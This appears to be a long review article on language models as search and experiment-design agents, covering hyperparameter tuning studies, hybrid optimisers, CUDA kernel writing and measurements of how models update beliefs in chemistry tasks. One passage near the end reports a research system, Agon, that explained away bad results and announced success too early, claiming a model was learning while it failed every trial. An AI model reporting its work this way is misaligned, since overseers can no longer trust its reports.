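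The best result so far acts as an anchor, and the prompt may strengthen its effect by stating the best loss on a separate line. Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, this anchor is relevant. Good solutions lie close together in many problems, so searching near the best one is reasonable.

Anchoring on the best result also differs from retaining a domain prior, because the model has to compare the losses to find the best point. Shuffling the feedback should therefore change its next proposal, but not the proposal of a model relying on a domain prior. In these experiments, the model uses the feedback, but the way it searches stays fixed.

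Redko and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the shape of the problems. The synthetic functions have many local minima, so a greedy search soon finds a good one, whereas the physical systems have isolated optima that require wider exploration. This explanation matches the averages, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results fit it less well. That model had the best record on the synthetic functions, 89–11, and its coverage there was 71%, well above that of CMA-ES.

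More exploration didn't help by itself either. When the researchers placed the models inside a tree search, coverage on the synthetic functions rose to 96%, but the plain models beat this version 87–13. The tree search version used up its trials exploring and rarely followed up promising areas, which the researchers attribute partly to their choice of settings. CMA-ES and Centaur, a hybrid that lets a language model override CMA-ES's proposals, better balanced exploring with following up promising areas.

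### Is unfamiliarity the cause?

The claim about familiar and unfamiliar languages depends on how much of each the models saw in training, which the researchers had to infer. TVM code is rarer than CUDA in The Stack, a large collection of public code. The models' output also had higher entropy in TVM IR for every operation and model, meaning they were less certain of each next token. Unfamiliarity could explain the higher entropy, but so could TVM IR allowing more valid ways to continue a program.

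An earlier version of the paper argues more generally that a Bayesian optimiser's uncertainty about the best candidate cannot rise on average as results come in, whereas a model with frozen weights has no such guarantee and may retain some uncertainty that no context can remove. The argument is correct, but it doesn't establish how much uncertainty remains for any particular language. Reducing uncertainty is also not enough, since a model that always proposes a tile size of 32 has zero entropy but still chooses badly for large matrices.

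Evidence from another rare language suggests the opposite. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, a functional language with about 2,300 public GitHub repositories, compared with 24 million for Python. GPT-5 solved 22 at the first attempt and 54 when given up to 20 rounds of compiler errors and failed tests.

The type of feedback seems to have mattered. Reports of failed tests from the exercise website raised the total only to 27, and five rounds of them did no better than one. Most later attempts on hard exercises went into fixing compiler errors. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found that models fixed syntax and runtime errors much more easily than logic errors. Reasoning models also used the feedback far better than other models.

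The Idris loop stopped as soon as a program passed all its local tests, so later revisions could never break a working program. In the simple model above, $b$ is 0 and the share of working code cannot fall. A fairer comparison of CUDA and TVM IR would start both agents from working code and allow both to leave it unchanged. If the TVM IR results still declined while the CUDA results improved, unfamiliarity would be a much better explanation. Redko and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in other ways.

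Stronger models now write very fast CUDA kernels when they can measure their own work. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose agent a GPU and asked it to write a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as an existing one, without looking at the existing kernel's code. The agent wrote its own correctness tests and timing software. Running mainly on Claude Fable 5.1, it produced kernels that were faster than the best human-maintained library on 8 of 10 operations, with average speedups of 1.14 to 2.34 times.

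Each of those sessions optimised a kernel for one input size. A specialised system with a library of expert knowledge and a set workflow gave no overall gain on such tasks when it used the same model, but it did help when the agent had to cover every input size in an operation's definition. Chen and colleagues didn't test the agent without measurements, so their results don't show how much of its success came from feedback and how much from what the model already knew about writing kernels.

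## Choosing training settings from past scores

Anyone who trains a neural network has to choose some settings in advance, called *hyperparameters*, while training adjusts the network's weights. The most important hyperparameter is usually the *learning rate*, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too low, the network barely improves in the time available, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. Other hyperparameters include the number of examples per step (the batch size), a penalty on large weights (weight decay), and the training optimiser, which is the rule for turning errors into changes to the weights. Common training optimisers such as SGD and AdamW work within a single training run, whereas a classical optimiser such as CMA-ES compares whole runs to find better settings.

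Papers, tutorials and public code usually state the settings used, so the conventional values appear many times in language models' training data. A model can therefore suggest a sensible learning rate before the first training run. The best value still depends on the network, the data and the time available, and scores from earlier runs should show where the convention is wrong.

### One large step, then small ones

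In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on four search tasks, three of which involved hyperparameters. In each round, the agent read detailed results for the current settings and proposed new ones. The software kept a change only if it improved the score on validation data, which the network had not trained on. The search ended after two consecutive rounds without improvement.

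The first round brought most of the gain in every task. In one task, the agent chose eight settings for fine-tuning a small language model to classify the sentiment of sentences. It read the training logs, concluded that the network was learning too slowly, raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0001, and made other changes. Validation accuracy rose by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points across three runs. The second round added 0.3 to 0.5 points, and later rounds added nothing.

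The early improvement can't be credited to the agent's prior alone, because the agent had already seen the logs from the starting settings when it made its first proposal. The starting learning rate was also far too low, which made it easy to improve in the first round. Optuna-TPE, a classical optimiser, reached similar settings in 20 trials, so the agent may have stopped improving because there was little left to gain.

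The influence of convention is clearer in an image task with 16 settings. Two of the three runs ended with the same 16 values, including a learning rate of 0.0015 and a weight decay of 0.015. One run reached them after three accepted changes and the other after one. The third run kept the original training optimiser and scored 84.1% on the test images, slightly below the 84.5% of the starting settings.

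The three runs averaged 85.2% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for the best of 30 random trials. But 60% of the random trials scored below 15%, and none of the agent's roughly 25 trials did. The prior was evidently more useful for avoiding very bad settings than for finding the best ones.

In another task, the agent tuned 12 settings of XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict people's income from census data. It always ended in the same region, with trees five to seven levels deep. Li ran three agents in parallel with instructions to search in different ways, and they ended up there too. CMA-ES found a good combination outside that region, with trees eight levels deep and an unusual pair of penalties.

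It isn't clear that staying in the conventional region did any harm. The scores of all the methods, including the program's default settings, differed by at most 0.0025 on a 0-to-1 scale. Li estimates that three runs per method can't reliably distinguish differences below about 0.005.

The kind of feedback did affect one setting, the weight on the rarer income group. A simpler agent saw only its ten best settings and their scores, which were not enough to correct the default weight of 1, meaning no extra weight. It kept the weight close to 1 in all three runs, although the other group was about three times as large. The full agent examined the results in more detail, noticed the imbalance, and set the weight to 3 or 4.

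### A head start from the default

A language model's early lead over a classical optimiser may not come from the model. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, using eight datasets with five runs on each. The task was to choose one of four kinds of classifier and its settings. The table shows the average accuracy of the best settings found so far, measured by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for checking.

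| Trials so far | Claude Haiku | Random search | Optuna-TPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 89.0% | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| 12 | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| 40 | – | 90.0% | 90.1% |

Before calling Haiku, the software tested a fixed default, a random forest with 100 trees, which scored 88.7%. This default explains Haiku's apparent five-point head start over random search. Earlier systems of this type also started from a default. Haiku's own proposals added 0.40 points over the 12 trials and nothing on separate test data.

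Rodrigues and colleagues then had random search try the same default first. Haiku led by 0.20 points after two trials, had lost its lead by the fifth, and was 0.37 points behind after 12. They recommend starting a classical optimiser from a sensible default and leaving the language model out.

That advice is less convincing for stronger models. The 0.40-point figure is for Haiku, but Rodrigues and colleagues also tested six other models in the same loop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max reached 89.9% after 12 proposals, 1.2 points above the default. Sonnet's first proposal alone added 0.9 points. On the test data, nearly all of the two models' lead over the other five came from a single dataset.

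That dataset, called "vehicle", also produced the worst failure. The default scored 73.5% on the test data, while random search and TPE found settings that scored 82.4% and 81.4%. Sonnet and Qwen reached 82.0%, but the other five models scored between 73% and 75%. Extending Haiku's search from 12 trials to 40 didn't improve its best cross-validation score.

Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that the models stuck to their prior. But the models might instead have anchored on the default, because the prompt presented it as the best result so far. Starting the search from a different default would help separate these explanations. If the models stayed near the new default, the prompt would be the more likely cause.

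### Hundreds of trials on a small language model

Twelve trials may be too few for a model to learn much from its results. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave each method 24 hours on one GPU, enough for about 300 or more trials. They used *autoresearch*, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. Each training run lasts five minutes. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The original settings score about 0.991.

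Some methods could choose only 14 settings, while others could rewrite the training code. The spread in the table is the typical standard deviation of a setting across trials, with each setting's range rescaled to 0–1. Scores are averages over three runs.

| Method | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% | 0.196 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing code | 0.9770 | 5% | – |
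| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% | 0.158 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, editing code | 0.9814 | 12% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B, predicting scores (LLAMBO) | 0.9862 | 48% | 0.252 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% | 0.273 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing settings | 0.9904 | 1% | 0.035 |

Qwen did worse than random search when it chose the settings directly. After nearly 300 trials, it had barely improved on the original settings. Its trials rarely ran out of memory, but it varied the settings only about an eighth as much as random search did. Redko and colleagues had seen models search close to their best result so far, and Qwen did the same here, leaving almost the whole range unexplored.

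LLAMBO has the opposite problem. Its language model predicts how untried settings would score, and a separate rule uses the predictions to pick the next trial. Almost half of its trials ran out of memory, even though the prompt included earlier failures. Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign that small and medium-sized models struggle to keep track of a long search. They also cite a second version, in which 61% of trials failed. But in that version the model didn't see failed trials when making its predictions, so the result is weak evidence that it couldn't learn from them.

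The results provide less evidence about stronger models. The researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning, though reasoning helps models update in other tasks, and they tested Opus 4.6 only on code editing and in a hybrid system. Opus's code-editing result is better described as a tie with TPE. Ferreira and colleagues say Opus fell short, but the two average scores differ by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the typical variation between runs.

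Letting an agent rewrite the code can also make its results worse. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, adapted autoresearch to English text, proteins and drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. On the molecules, an agent that could change only hyperparameters improved the score by about 0.015, compared with 0.010 for one that could also redesign the network. On English, however, changes to the network's design accounted for 81% of the agent's improvement.

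The agent also produced different designs for the three kinds of data, but the data evidently didn't require them. Each of the 41 changes Wijaya tested on the other kinds of data worked there with less than a 1% loss in performance. Wijaya attributes the differences to the path each search happened to take, although the model's associations with molecules and language could also have caused them.

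### Sharing the search with CMA-ES

Ferreira and colleagues also built *Centaur*, a hybrid that gives a language model access to the internal state of CMA-ES. A trial works as follows:

1. CMA-ES draws a set of values from its cloud of promising settings.
2. On about 30% of trials, the software shows this proposal to the language model, together with the centre, size and shape of the cloud, the five best results and the last 20 trials. The model can replace the proposal, and it nearly always does.
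3. The software trains the network with the chosen settings.
4. CMA-ES updates its cloud with the result, even if the language model made the choice.

The model can therefore apply knowledge of neural networks without keeping track of the search. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit GPUs, and chose a type of attention that uses less memory. The result was the best in that run so far.

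Centaur scored 0.9763 with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 0.9785 for CMA-ES alone (lower is better). This difference is only about one standard error because CMA-ES's scores varied so much across its three runs. With Opus 4.6, Centaur scored 0.9739, the best average in the study, and its lead over CMA-ES was about twice as large.

Domain knowledge may not explain all of the benefit. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the language model chose the settings in 32% of the trials but produced only 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more likely to lead to an improvement than those from CMA-ES. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters also helped about as much as the 27-billion version. Perhaps CMA-ES benefits from occasional proposals from any other source. Replacing the language model's proposals with random changes would test this.

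Too many proposals from the language model made the search worse. When the 27-billion-parameter model chose 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, nearly as bad as when it was used alone. That figure comes from two runs, but they gave almost the same result.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a language model first and an evolutionary algorithm second. The model proposes whole network designs, learns from their scores, and then turns its best design into a template with interchangeable parts. The algorithm searches for the best combination of those parts. The model typically found good designs quickly and then stopped improving. On several tasks, switching to the algorithm at that point gave better results than using the same number of trials for more proposals from the model.

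When Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks ten times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the algorithm significantly improved the model's designs on three tasks. On the other three, the average test error rose slightly. The algorithm can combine only the parts the model puts in the template, so a narrow prior can still limit the search.

### What a model does when it knows the subject

Most of these studies tell the model what it is working on. Jeong and colleagues tested whether that helps by running four tasks with and without a description of the subject, letting the model inspect the data in both cases. The table shows the test error.

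| Task | Subject withheld | Subject given |
|---|---|---|
| Add three handwritten digits | 2.42% | 0.88% |
| Multiply three handwritten digits and give the last digit | 3.53% | 1.03% |
| Identify the author of three words | 44.17% | 43.93% |
| Predict the result of a chess game | 31.39% | 35.34% |

Knowing the subject helped the agent a great deal with the digits, where a good network has to recognise each digit and then do arithmetic. But it appeared to make the chess network worse. Judging by the logs, this may be because the agent tested less. Without a description, it tried several simple types of model on the data before recommending a design. When it knew that the data came from chess, it skipped these tests and went straight to designs that seemed right for chess. Jeong and colleagues saw a similar tendency in the tasks where the description helped.

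It is doubtful, however, that the description worsened the chess result. The figures in the table come from single runs. Over ten runs without the description, the average error on the chess task was 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the 35.3% with the description is typical and the 31.4% without it was lucky. The agent had also worked out from the data that the task was about chess. The observation about exploration doesn't depend on these scores, but it comes from reading logs, not from counting how often the agent skipped its tests.

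Researchers can test the effect of a domain prior by withholding the subject, and the effect of feedback by withholding the results. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) gives an agent the logs and scores from an experiment in a real research repository and has it choose the next settings from a fixed list, repeating this for a set number of runs. Chan and Mora Jimenez cite the benchmark as a study that withholds feedback, and for its finding that the benefit of using an agent varies between tasks.

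### Twenty trials on a neural operator

Chan and Mora Jimenez changed both the description and the results, and measured how the model's next proposal responded. Their task involved a *neural operator*, a network that learns to predict how a physical system develops according to an equation. They used two equations. In the advection equation,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0,$$

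a pattern $u$ moves along at speed $\beta$ without changing shape. In Burgers' equation, the pattern also steepens and spreads out, and low viscosity produces sharp fronts that are hard to predict.

Each search started with a network trained for one physical situation and adapted it to another, such as a higher speed or the other equation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning at its highest setting, chose 12 settings in each of 20 trials. It received the equation, its earlier settings and scores, and details of how each training run had gone. The software requested three proposals each time and used the one closest to the other two, to avoid relying on one odd answer.

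Across 12 adaptation tasks with three runs each, the model finished with a lower test error than random search in all 36 runs and a lower error than TPE in 35. On the hardest version of Burgers' equation, its typical error was 0.020, compared with 0.052 for TPE and 0.070 for random search.

Much of this advantage was probably there from the start. The model's typical first proposal beat 91.7% of random settings, which made it about as good as the best of 11 random trials would be on average. The model wrote that proposal itself, so a supplied default doesn't explain its quality. TPE spent its first five trials on random settings and was still improving in several runs when the 20 trials ended. Applying Rodrigues's control here, by starting TPE from the model's first proposal, would show how much the model's later choices added.

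### How the equation changes the first proposal

The model's prior depended on the description it was given. Before any trial, Chan and Mora Jimenez gave the model a description with the advection equation, Burgers' equation or no equation, and collected 90 first proposals for each version. The median learning rate was 0.001 with the advection equation and 0.0005 with either Burgers' equation or no equation.

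In each group, the actual task involved advection for half of the proposals and Burgers' equation for the other half. The model gave nearly the same answers for both tasks, so the difference came from the displayed text. But the effect appeared only in this one setting. The proposals were also very conventional. The model could choose any learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.01, but the 180 proposals that followed one of the two equations contained only four different values.

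### Measuring the response to reassigned scores

To test feedback, Chan and Mora Jimenez went back to decisions the model had already made in the middle of a search. They reassigned the past scores among the past settings, asked for the next proposal again, and compared it with the original. This required a measure of how far apart two proposals $a$ and $a'$ are:

$$d(a,a') = \frac{1}{12}\left(\sum_{\text{numbers}} \left|\bar a_j - \bar a'_j\right| + \sum_{\text{categories}} \mathbf{1}[a_j \neq a'_j]\right).$$

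Eight of the 12 settings are numbers, which the formula rescales to between 0 and 1. The other four are categories, and each counts as 1 if it differs and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the original proposal has a learning rate of 0.0005, a rollout length of 2 and a weight of 0.1 on a penalty for violating a conservation law. (The rollout length is the number of steps the network has to predict in a row during training, using its own output as the next input.) The new proposal has a learning rate of 0.001, a rollout length of 4 and a penalty weight of 0.2, with everything else unchanged. The learning rate uses a logarithmic scale covering three powers of ten, so doubling it counts as $\log_{10} 2 / 3$, or 0.100. The penalty weight already runs from 0 to 1, so its change also counts as 0.100. Rollout length is a category and counts as 1:

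$$d = \frac{0.100 + 0.100 + 1}{12} = 0.100.$$

Changing the rollout length contributes 0.083 of this, while doubling the learning rate contributes only 0.008. A setting can therefore change a lot in practice while barely affecting the distance.

Reassigning the scores to different settings moved the next proposal 0.085 further from the original than rewriting the same scores in another notation did, a difference about the size of one changed category. The researchers made this comparison at an early, a middle and a late decision in each of 18 searches, and the difference was positive in all 18 searches. Changing the notation had no more effect than repeating the identical prompt, although it altered more characters than the reassignment did. The model was evidently responding to which scores went with which settings.

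The response differed between settings. The table shows how often the new proposal had a different value from the original one.

| Setting | Identical prompt | New notation | Reassigned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout length | 14.4% | 11.1% | 49.6% |
| Measure of error used in training | 15.9% | 16.7% | 40.4% |
| Learning-rate schedule | 14.1% | 13.3% | 25.9% |
| Training optimiser | 6.3% | 7.0% | 7.8% |

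The rollout length changed in about half of the proposals, but the choice of training optimiser hardly changed. The model may have been sticking to a default, or its choice may have been reasonable, because the only options were Adam and AdamW, which are closely related. Also, if the model had used AdamW in nearly every earlier trial, rearranging the scores could not have made Adam look better. The overall pattern is descriptive, because the researchers didn't test each setting separately for significance.

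A large change in a model's proposals may still be a poor response to the scores. Suppose the reassigned scores favour a rollout length of 1, and the original proposal used 4. A model that switches to 1 has followed the evidence, while one that switches to 8 has moved in the wrong direction, but the formula counts both changes as 1. The researchers also didn't train any networks with the new proposals. The evidence comes from one model and two fairly simple equations, and 20 trials give a prior little time to hurt the results.

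### Experts and the strongest recent models

The best models now choose experiments more efficiently than specialists do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field before starting. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but the same coding agent carried out the experiments for everyone.

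At least two experts attempted each problem, and the researchers compared the model with the best attempt. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. By the same measure, models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This test is much harder than beating random search, and it involves designing experiments instead of picking values from a list. But a model could be more efficient because it starts with better ideas or because it learns more from each result, and comparing final performance can't separate the two.

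In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

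Both findings could be true of the same model. If its first idea is usually better than an expert's, it can reach a good result with less computing power even when it revises that idea poorly. But the findings come from different tasks, judged by different standards. *TasteVal* measures progress for a given amount of computing power, while Epoch judged whether finished work was good enough to use.

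## Beliefs in chemistry and in altered physical laws

The experiments on genes, code and training settings mostly measured what models proposed next. Proposals don't always reflect beliefs, since a model may propose something different just to explore, or repeat a proposal after its belief has changed. Two research groups have therefore tried to measure the beliefs directly. One found that models hold on to their beliefs too strongly, while the other found that they overreact to new evidence.

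### Reading a belief from reasoning or choices

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, and Akke and colleagues both use a second model, the judge, to estimate a probability from the first model's written reasoning. In *Martingale Score*, this might be the probability that a predicted event will happen. In Akke and colleagues' study, which is about choosing chemical experiments, the judge estimates how likely each option is to be part of the best experiment. One set of options is 12 ligands, molecules that bind to a metal catalyst and change how it works.

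A model may not write down everything that influences it, so Akke and colleagues also infer beliefs from its choices. If there are $n$ options and one of them appears $k$ times in a batch of $b$ experiments, the inferred belief in that option is

$$q = \frac{k+1}{b+n}.$$

With 12 ligands and a batch of five, a ligand that appears three times gets 4/17, or 24%, and one that doesn't appear gets 1/17, or 6%.

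Across 13,484 reasoning traces, the two kinds of belief had a correlation of 0.76. The judge could usually see the final choices in the reasoning, which may explain some of the agreement. But it wasn't simply copying them, because 35% of batches left out an option with the highest stated belief.

### Why a rational agent can't predict its next change of belief

Suppose a chemist thinks there is a 70% chance that ligand A is the best one. A planned test succeeds 80% of the time if A is the best and 40% of the time if it isn't, so the overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68%. By Bayes' rule, a success would raise the chemist's belief to 82.4% and a failure would lower it to 43.8%. The average belief after the test is

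$$0.68 \times 82.4\% + 0.32 \times 43.8\% = 70\%.$$

The chemist can predict that the belief will probably rise, but a rise would be small and a fall would be large, so the expected change is zero. A chemist who expected tomorrow's belief to average 75% would already have reason to believe 75% today. Both tests of rational updating depend on the expected change being zero, which is called the *martingale property*.

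The *Martingale score* $M$ is the slope of a line fitted to many changes of belief:

$$\Delta b = M\,b + c + \text{error}.$$

Here $b$ is the current belief, $\Delta b$ is the next change and $c$ is a constant. A rational agent has a slope of zero. With a positive slope, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a negative slope, beliefs tend to move back towards the middle, as they would after overshooting.

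*Excess movement*, which the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin introduced, compares how far beliefs move with how much certainty the agent gains. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities. Uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so it starts at 1 − 0.7² − 0.3², or 0.42, in the chemist's case. After the test it averages 0.355, a reduction of 0.065. The average movement is also 0.065:

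$$0.68 \times 2(0.124)^2 + 0.32 \times 2(0.2625)^2 = 0.065.$$

The excess, movement minus reduction, is therefore zero. If an agent's beliefs swing back and forth, they move a lot without the agent becoming more certain, so the excess is positive.

Both tests give a perfectly rational agent a score of zero, but they also give zero to an agent that ignores every result, because its beliefs never change.

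### How noise imitates overreaction

A judge sometimes misreads a belief. If a model's belief stays at 70% but the judge reads it as 75%, the next reading will on average be back at 70%, as if the model had overshot and corrected itself. Over many readings, a rational agent would get a score of

$$M = -\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(b)+\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the judge's errors and $\mathrm{Var}(b)$ is the variance of the true beliefs. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the errors one of 5 points, the score is −0.0025/0.0425, or −0.06.

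To correct for this, Akke and colleagues use the reading from one step earlier:

$$\tilde M = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta b_t,\, b_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,\, b_{t-1})}.$$

The error in that earlier reading is unrelated to the errors in the two readings that make up the change, so the bias disappears on average. In a test on 300 simulated campaigns by a perfectly rational agent, with noise added to its beliefs, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002. A similar correction reduced the agent's excess movement from 0.024 to about zero. The method assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so a misreading that lasts a few steps and then fades would still look like overreaction.

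### Reasoning without new data

He and colleagues tested six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The questions covered forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned step by step without receiving new information, and the judge estimated their belief after each step.

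The Martingale score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and standing instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.1, the gap between a claim that starts at 80% and one that starts at 30% widens by 5 points with each step. Noise can't explain this result, because noise lowers the score.

Telling models to question their own views hardly helped, lowering the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated each other, they showed no significant entrenchment on forecasts, but on papers the debates scored higher than solo reasoning in 13 of 18 comparisons. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models that was trained to reason at length, entrenched the least.

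Setups with higher scores made worse forecasts. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were slightly worse than answering 50% every time. He et al. describe the link as causal, but they found it by comparing setups, and general overconfidence could worsen both the scores and the forecasts.

The measured effect is closer to amplification than to ignoring evidence, since beliefs grew stronger without new evidence. The judge may also account for part of the effect. If a model has a fixed belief before it starts writing, and the judge becomes convinced only gradually as the arguments accumulate, the score will be positive even though the model's belief never changed. The study leaves the response to new external evidence for later work.

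### Ten batches of chemistry experiments

Akke and colleagues did supply new evidence. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets covering chemical reactions, proteins, peptides, catalysts and solar-cell molecules. The number of candidates per dataset ranged from 301 to 159,129. Because the datasets already contained measurements for most or all of the candidates, software could look up each result. Each campaign consisted of ten batches of 3 to 10 experiments, and the researchers ran 15 campaigns per condition.

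They used three prompts to vary the domain prior. The default prompt named the task and the chemicals and listed their properties. The alias prompt kept the properties but replaced names with labels such as "ligand_1". The blind prompt removed the chemistry altogether and gave the options unrelated names such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". (Amino acids kept their names in the alias prompt, since models can recognise them from almost any description.)

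An eighth dataset shows why this control matters. The models consistently included one of the three best of its 192 candidates in their first batch when given the default prompt. They stopped doing so with aliases, which suggests they had memorised the answer. The researchers left this dataset out of the main results.

On the other datasets, chemical information helped about as much as one batch of experiments on average, but the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 2.6 batches. The models did better than the best classical method on the solar-cell molecules and on one peptide task, and did worse elsewhere.

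The belief measures pointed to overreaction. Excess movement was positive, meaning that beliefs moved further than the gain in certainty justified, and the corrected Martingale score was negative. Both results held at every step and with all three prompts. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones, though some of that difference is reasonable because the first results should be the most informative. Akke and colleagues conclude that the first results overwrite most of the prior. But the blind prompt produced the same pattern with no chemistry to overwrite, so the overreaction seems to come from how models treat data in general. A handful of results from thousands of candidates is weak evidence, which people also overreact to.

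The finding has two other possible explanations. An overconfident judge would exaggerate every swing, and the noise correction wouldn't remove that. The stated beliefs were overconfident, and the researchers can't tell whether the model or the judge is responsible. Beliefs inferred from choices avoid this problem and gave the same result, but an agent that deliberately tries different options in each batch will seem to keep changing its mind. The agreement between the two measures strengthens the finding, though neither rules out every alternative.

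### New options close to old results

The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, and 94% of the ideas they described as exploratory included at least one option that appeared in the next batch. But nearly every classical strategy moved further from its earlier experiments than the models did, and how strongly a model stated its intention to explore was almost unrelated to how far its proposals moved.

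Both can be true because an experiment combines several options. Suppose a reaction has five components, and a model tries a new solvent but keeps the ligand, base, temperature and concentration from its best result. Because only the solvent is new, the outcome is less uncertain than it would be if all five had changed.

The researchers then gave the models a tool that ran the classical optimiser and reported its predictions and uncertainties. This moved the models' choices about halfway towards those of the classical methods that seek out uncertainty. When the researchers also removed the table of past results from the prompt, so that the models could use the data only through the tool, the models favoured uncertain candidates about as much as Thompson sampling does. Thompson sampling is a classical method that explores by drawing at random from its current probability distribution.

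The table of past results therefore seems to keep models near old candidates. But without the table, a model has little besides the tool's ranking to guide its choices, so the tool accounts for some of the exploration that returns when the table is removed. The extra exploration also didn't reliably improve results.

An instruction to consider every candidate barely changed the exploration measures, although a similar instruction had helped greatly in the bandit tasks. A model can follow such an instruction literally with three arms, but not with 1,728 reactions and 50 experiments. Akke and colleagues add that this clustering might explain the null result with shuffled gene data, because shuffling leaves the same candidates in the context.

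### The ligand GPT-5.4 rarely tried

Some of the models' prior beliefs about chemistry persisted through all ten batches. In one dataset, the task was to find the best conditions for a palladium-catalyzed reaction that joins two molecules. The best ligand was CgMe-PPh, but the most widely known is X-Phos. A Google Scholar search for X-Phos with palladium returned 2,600 results, compared with 13 for CgMe-PPh. The table shows how often two of the models chose each ligand. Random choice would select each one 8.3% of the time.

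| Model and ligand | Default prompt | Blind prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, CgMe-PPh | 5.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4, X-Phos | 63.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5, CgMe-PPh | 12.7% | 33.9% |

GPT-5.4 found the best ligand, CgMe-PPh, when the names were hidden, and used it in almost half of its experiments. When the names were visible, it chose CgMe-PPh less often than random selection would have. In a fifth of its campaigns, it never mentioned the ligand in its reasoning. When it did, it often described the ligand as risky but possibly valuable, then usually chose another. The other three models showed no significant aversion to CgMe-PPh.

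As with the tank top that Gemini never tried in the bandit task, results for the favourite say little about the untested option.

Feedback partly corrected another prior. In a protein task, naming the enzyme, TrpB, raised the share of the amino acid tryptophan in the first batch from 4.8% to 6.5%. Tryptophan was a poor choice, as it made up only 0.2% of the positions in the best variants. In this task, the models tested the option they favoured and saw it fail. Over the whole campaign, the difference was no longer significant, though the models never gave up tryptophan completely.

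### How overreaction and retention can coexist

An agent can overreact on average and still hold on to a prior. For example, suppose it considers three ligands, and its beliefs change as follows.

| Ligand | Before | After batch 1 | After batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Phos | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| BrettPhos | 28% | 68% | 28% |
| CgMe-PPh | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Each batch shifts 40 percentage points of belief between the first two ligands and leaves the belief in CgMe-PPh unchanged, so the movement is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 per batch, or 0.64 in total. The agent ends up as uncertain as it began, so all of this movement is excess.

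An average over many options, tasks and models can therefore show strong overreaction while a belief about one untested option stays fixed. Akke and colleagues say their results rule out entrenchment, but the results are evidence against it only as the general pattern, not in every individual belief. Both errors can also occur within one research system. *Agon* (2026) describes a system that sometimes explained away bad results and sometimes announced success too early. In one case, the system reported that a model was learning because the model's training error had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, although the model still failed every trial of the actual task.

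### When the prompt supplies the prior

The chemistry experiments have no exact answer for how far a belief should move, because nobody told the models how probable each result was under each hypothesis. Filbry and colleagues specified these probabilities for their invented proteins and compared the models with a Bayesian agent that had the same prior and the same results.

In one example there are four proteins, each equally likely at first, and a measurement of −1.47. For a protein called Xylocorein, measurements are normally distributed with a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, which gives the result a likelihood of 0.354. The only other plausible protein, Nebulase, has a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81, for a likelihood of about 0.012. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore

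$$\frac{0.354}{0.354+0.012} = 0.967.$$

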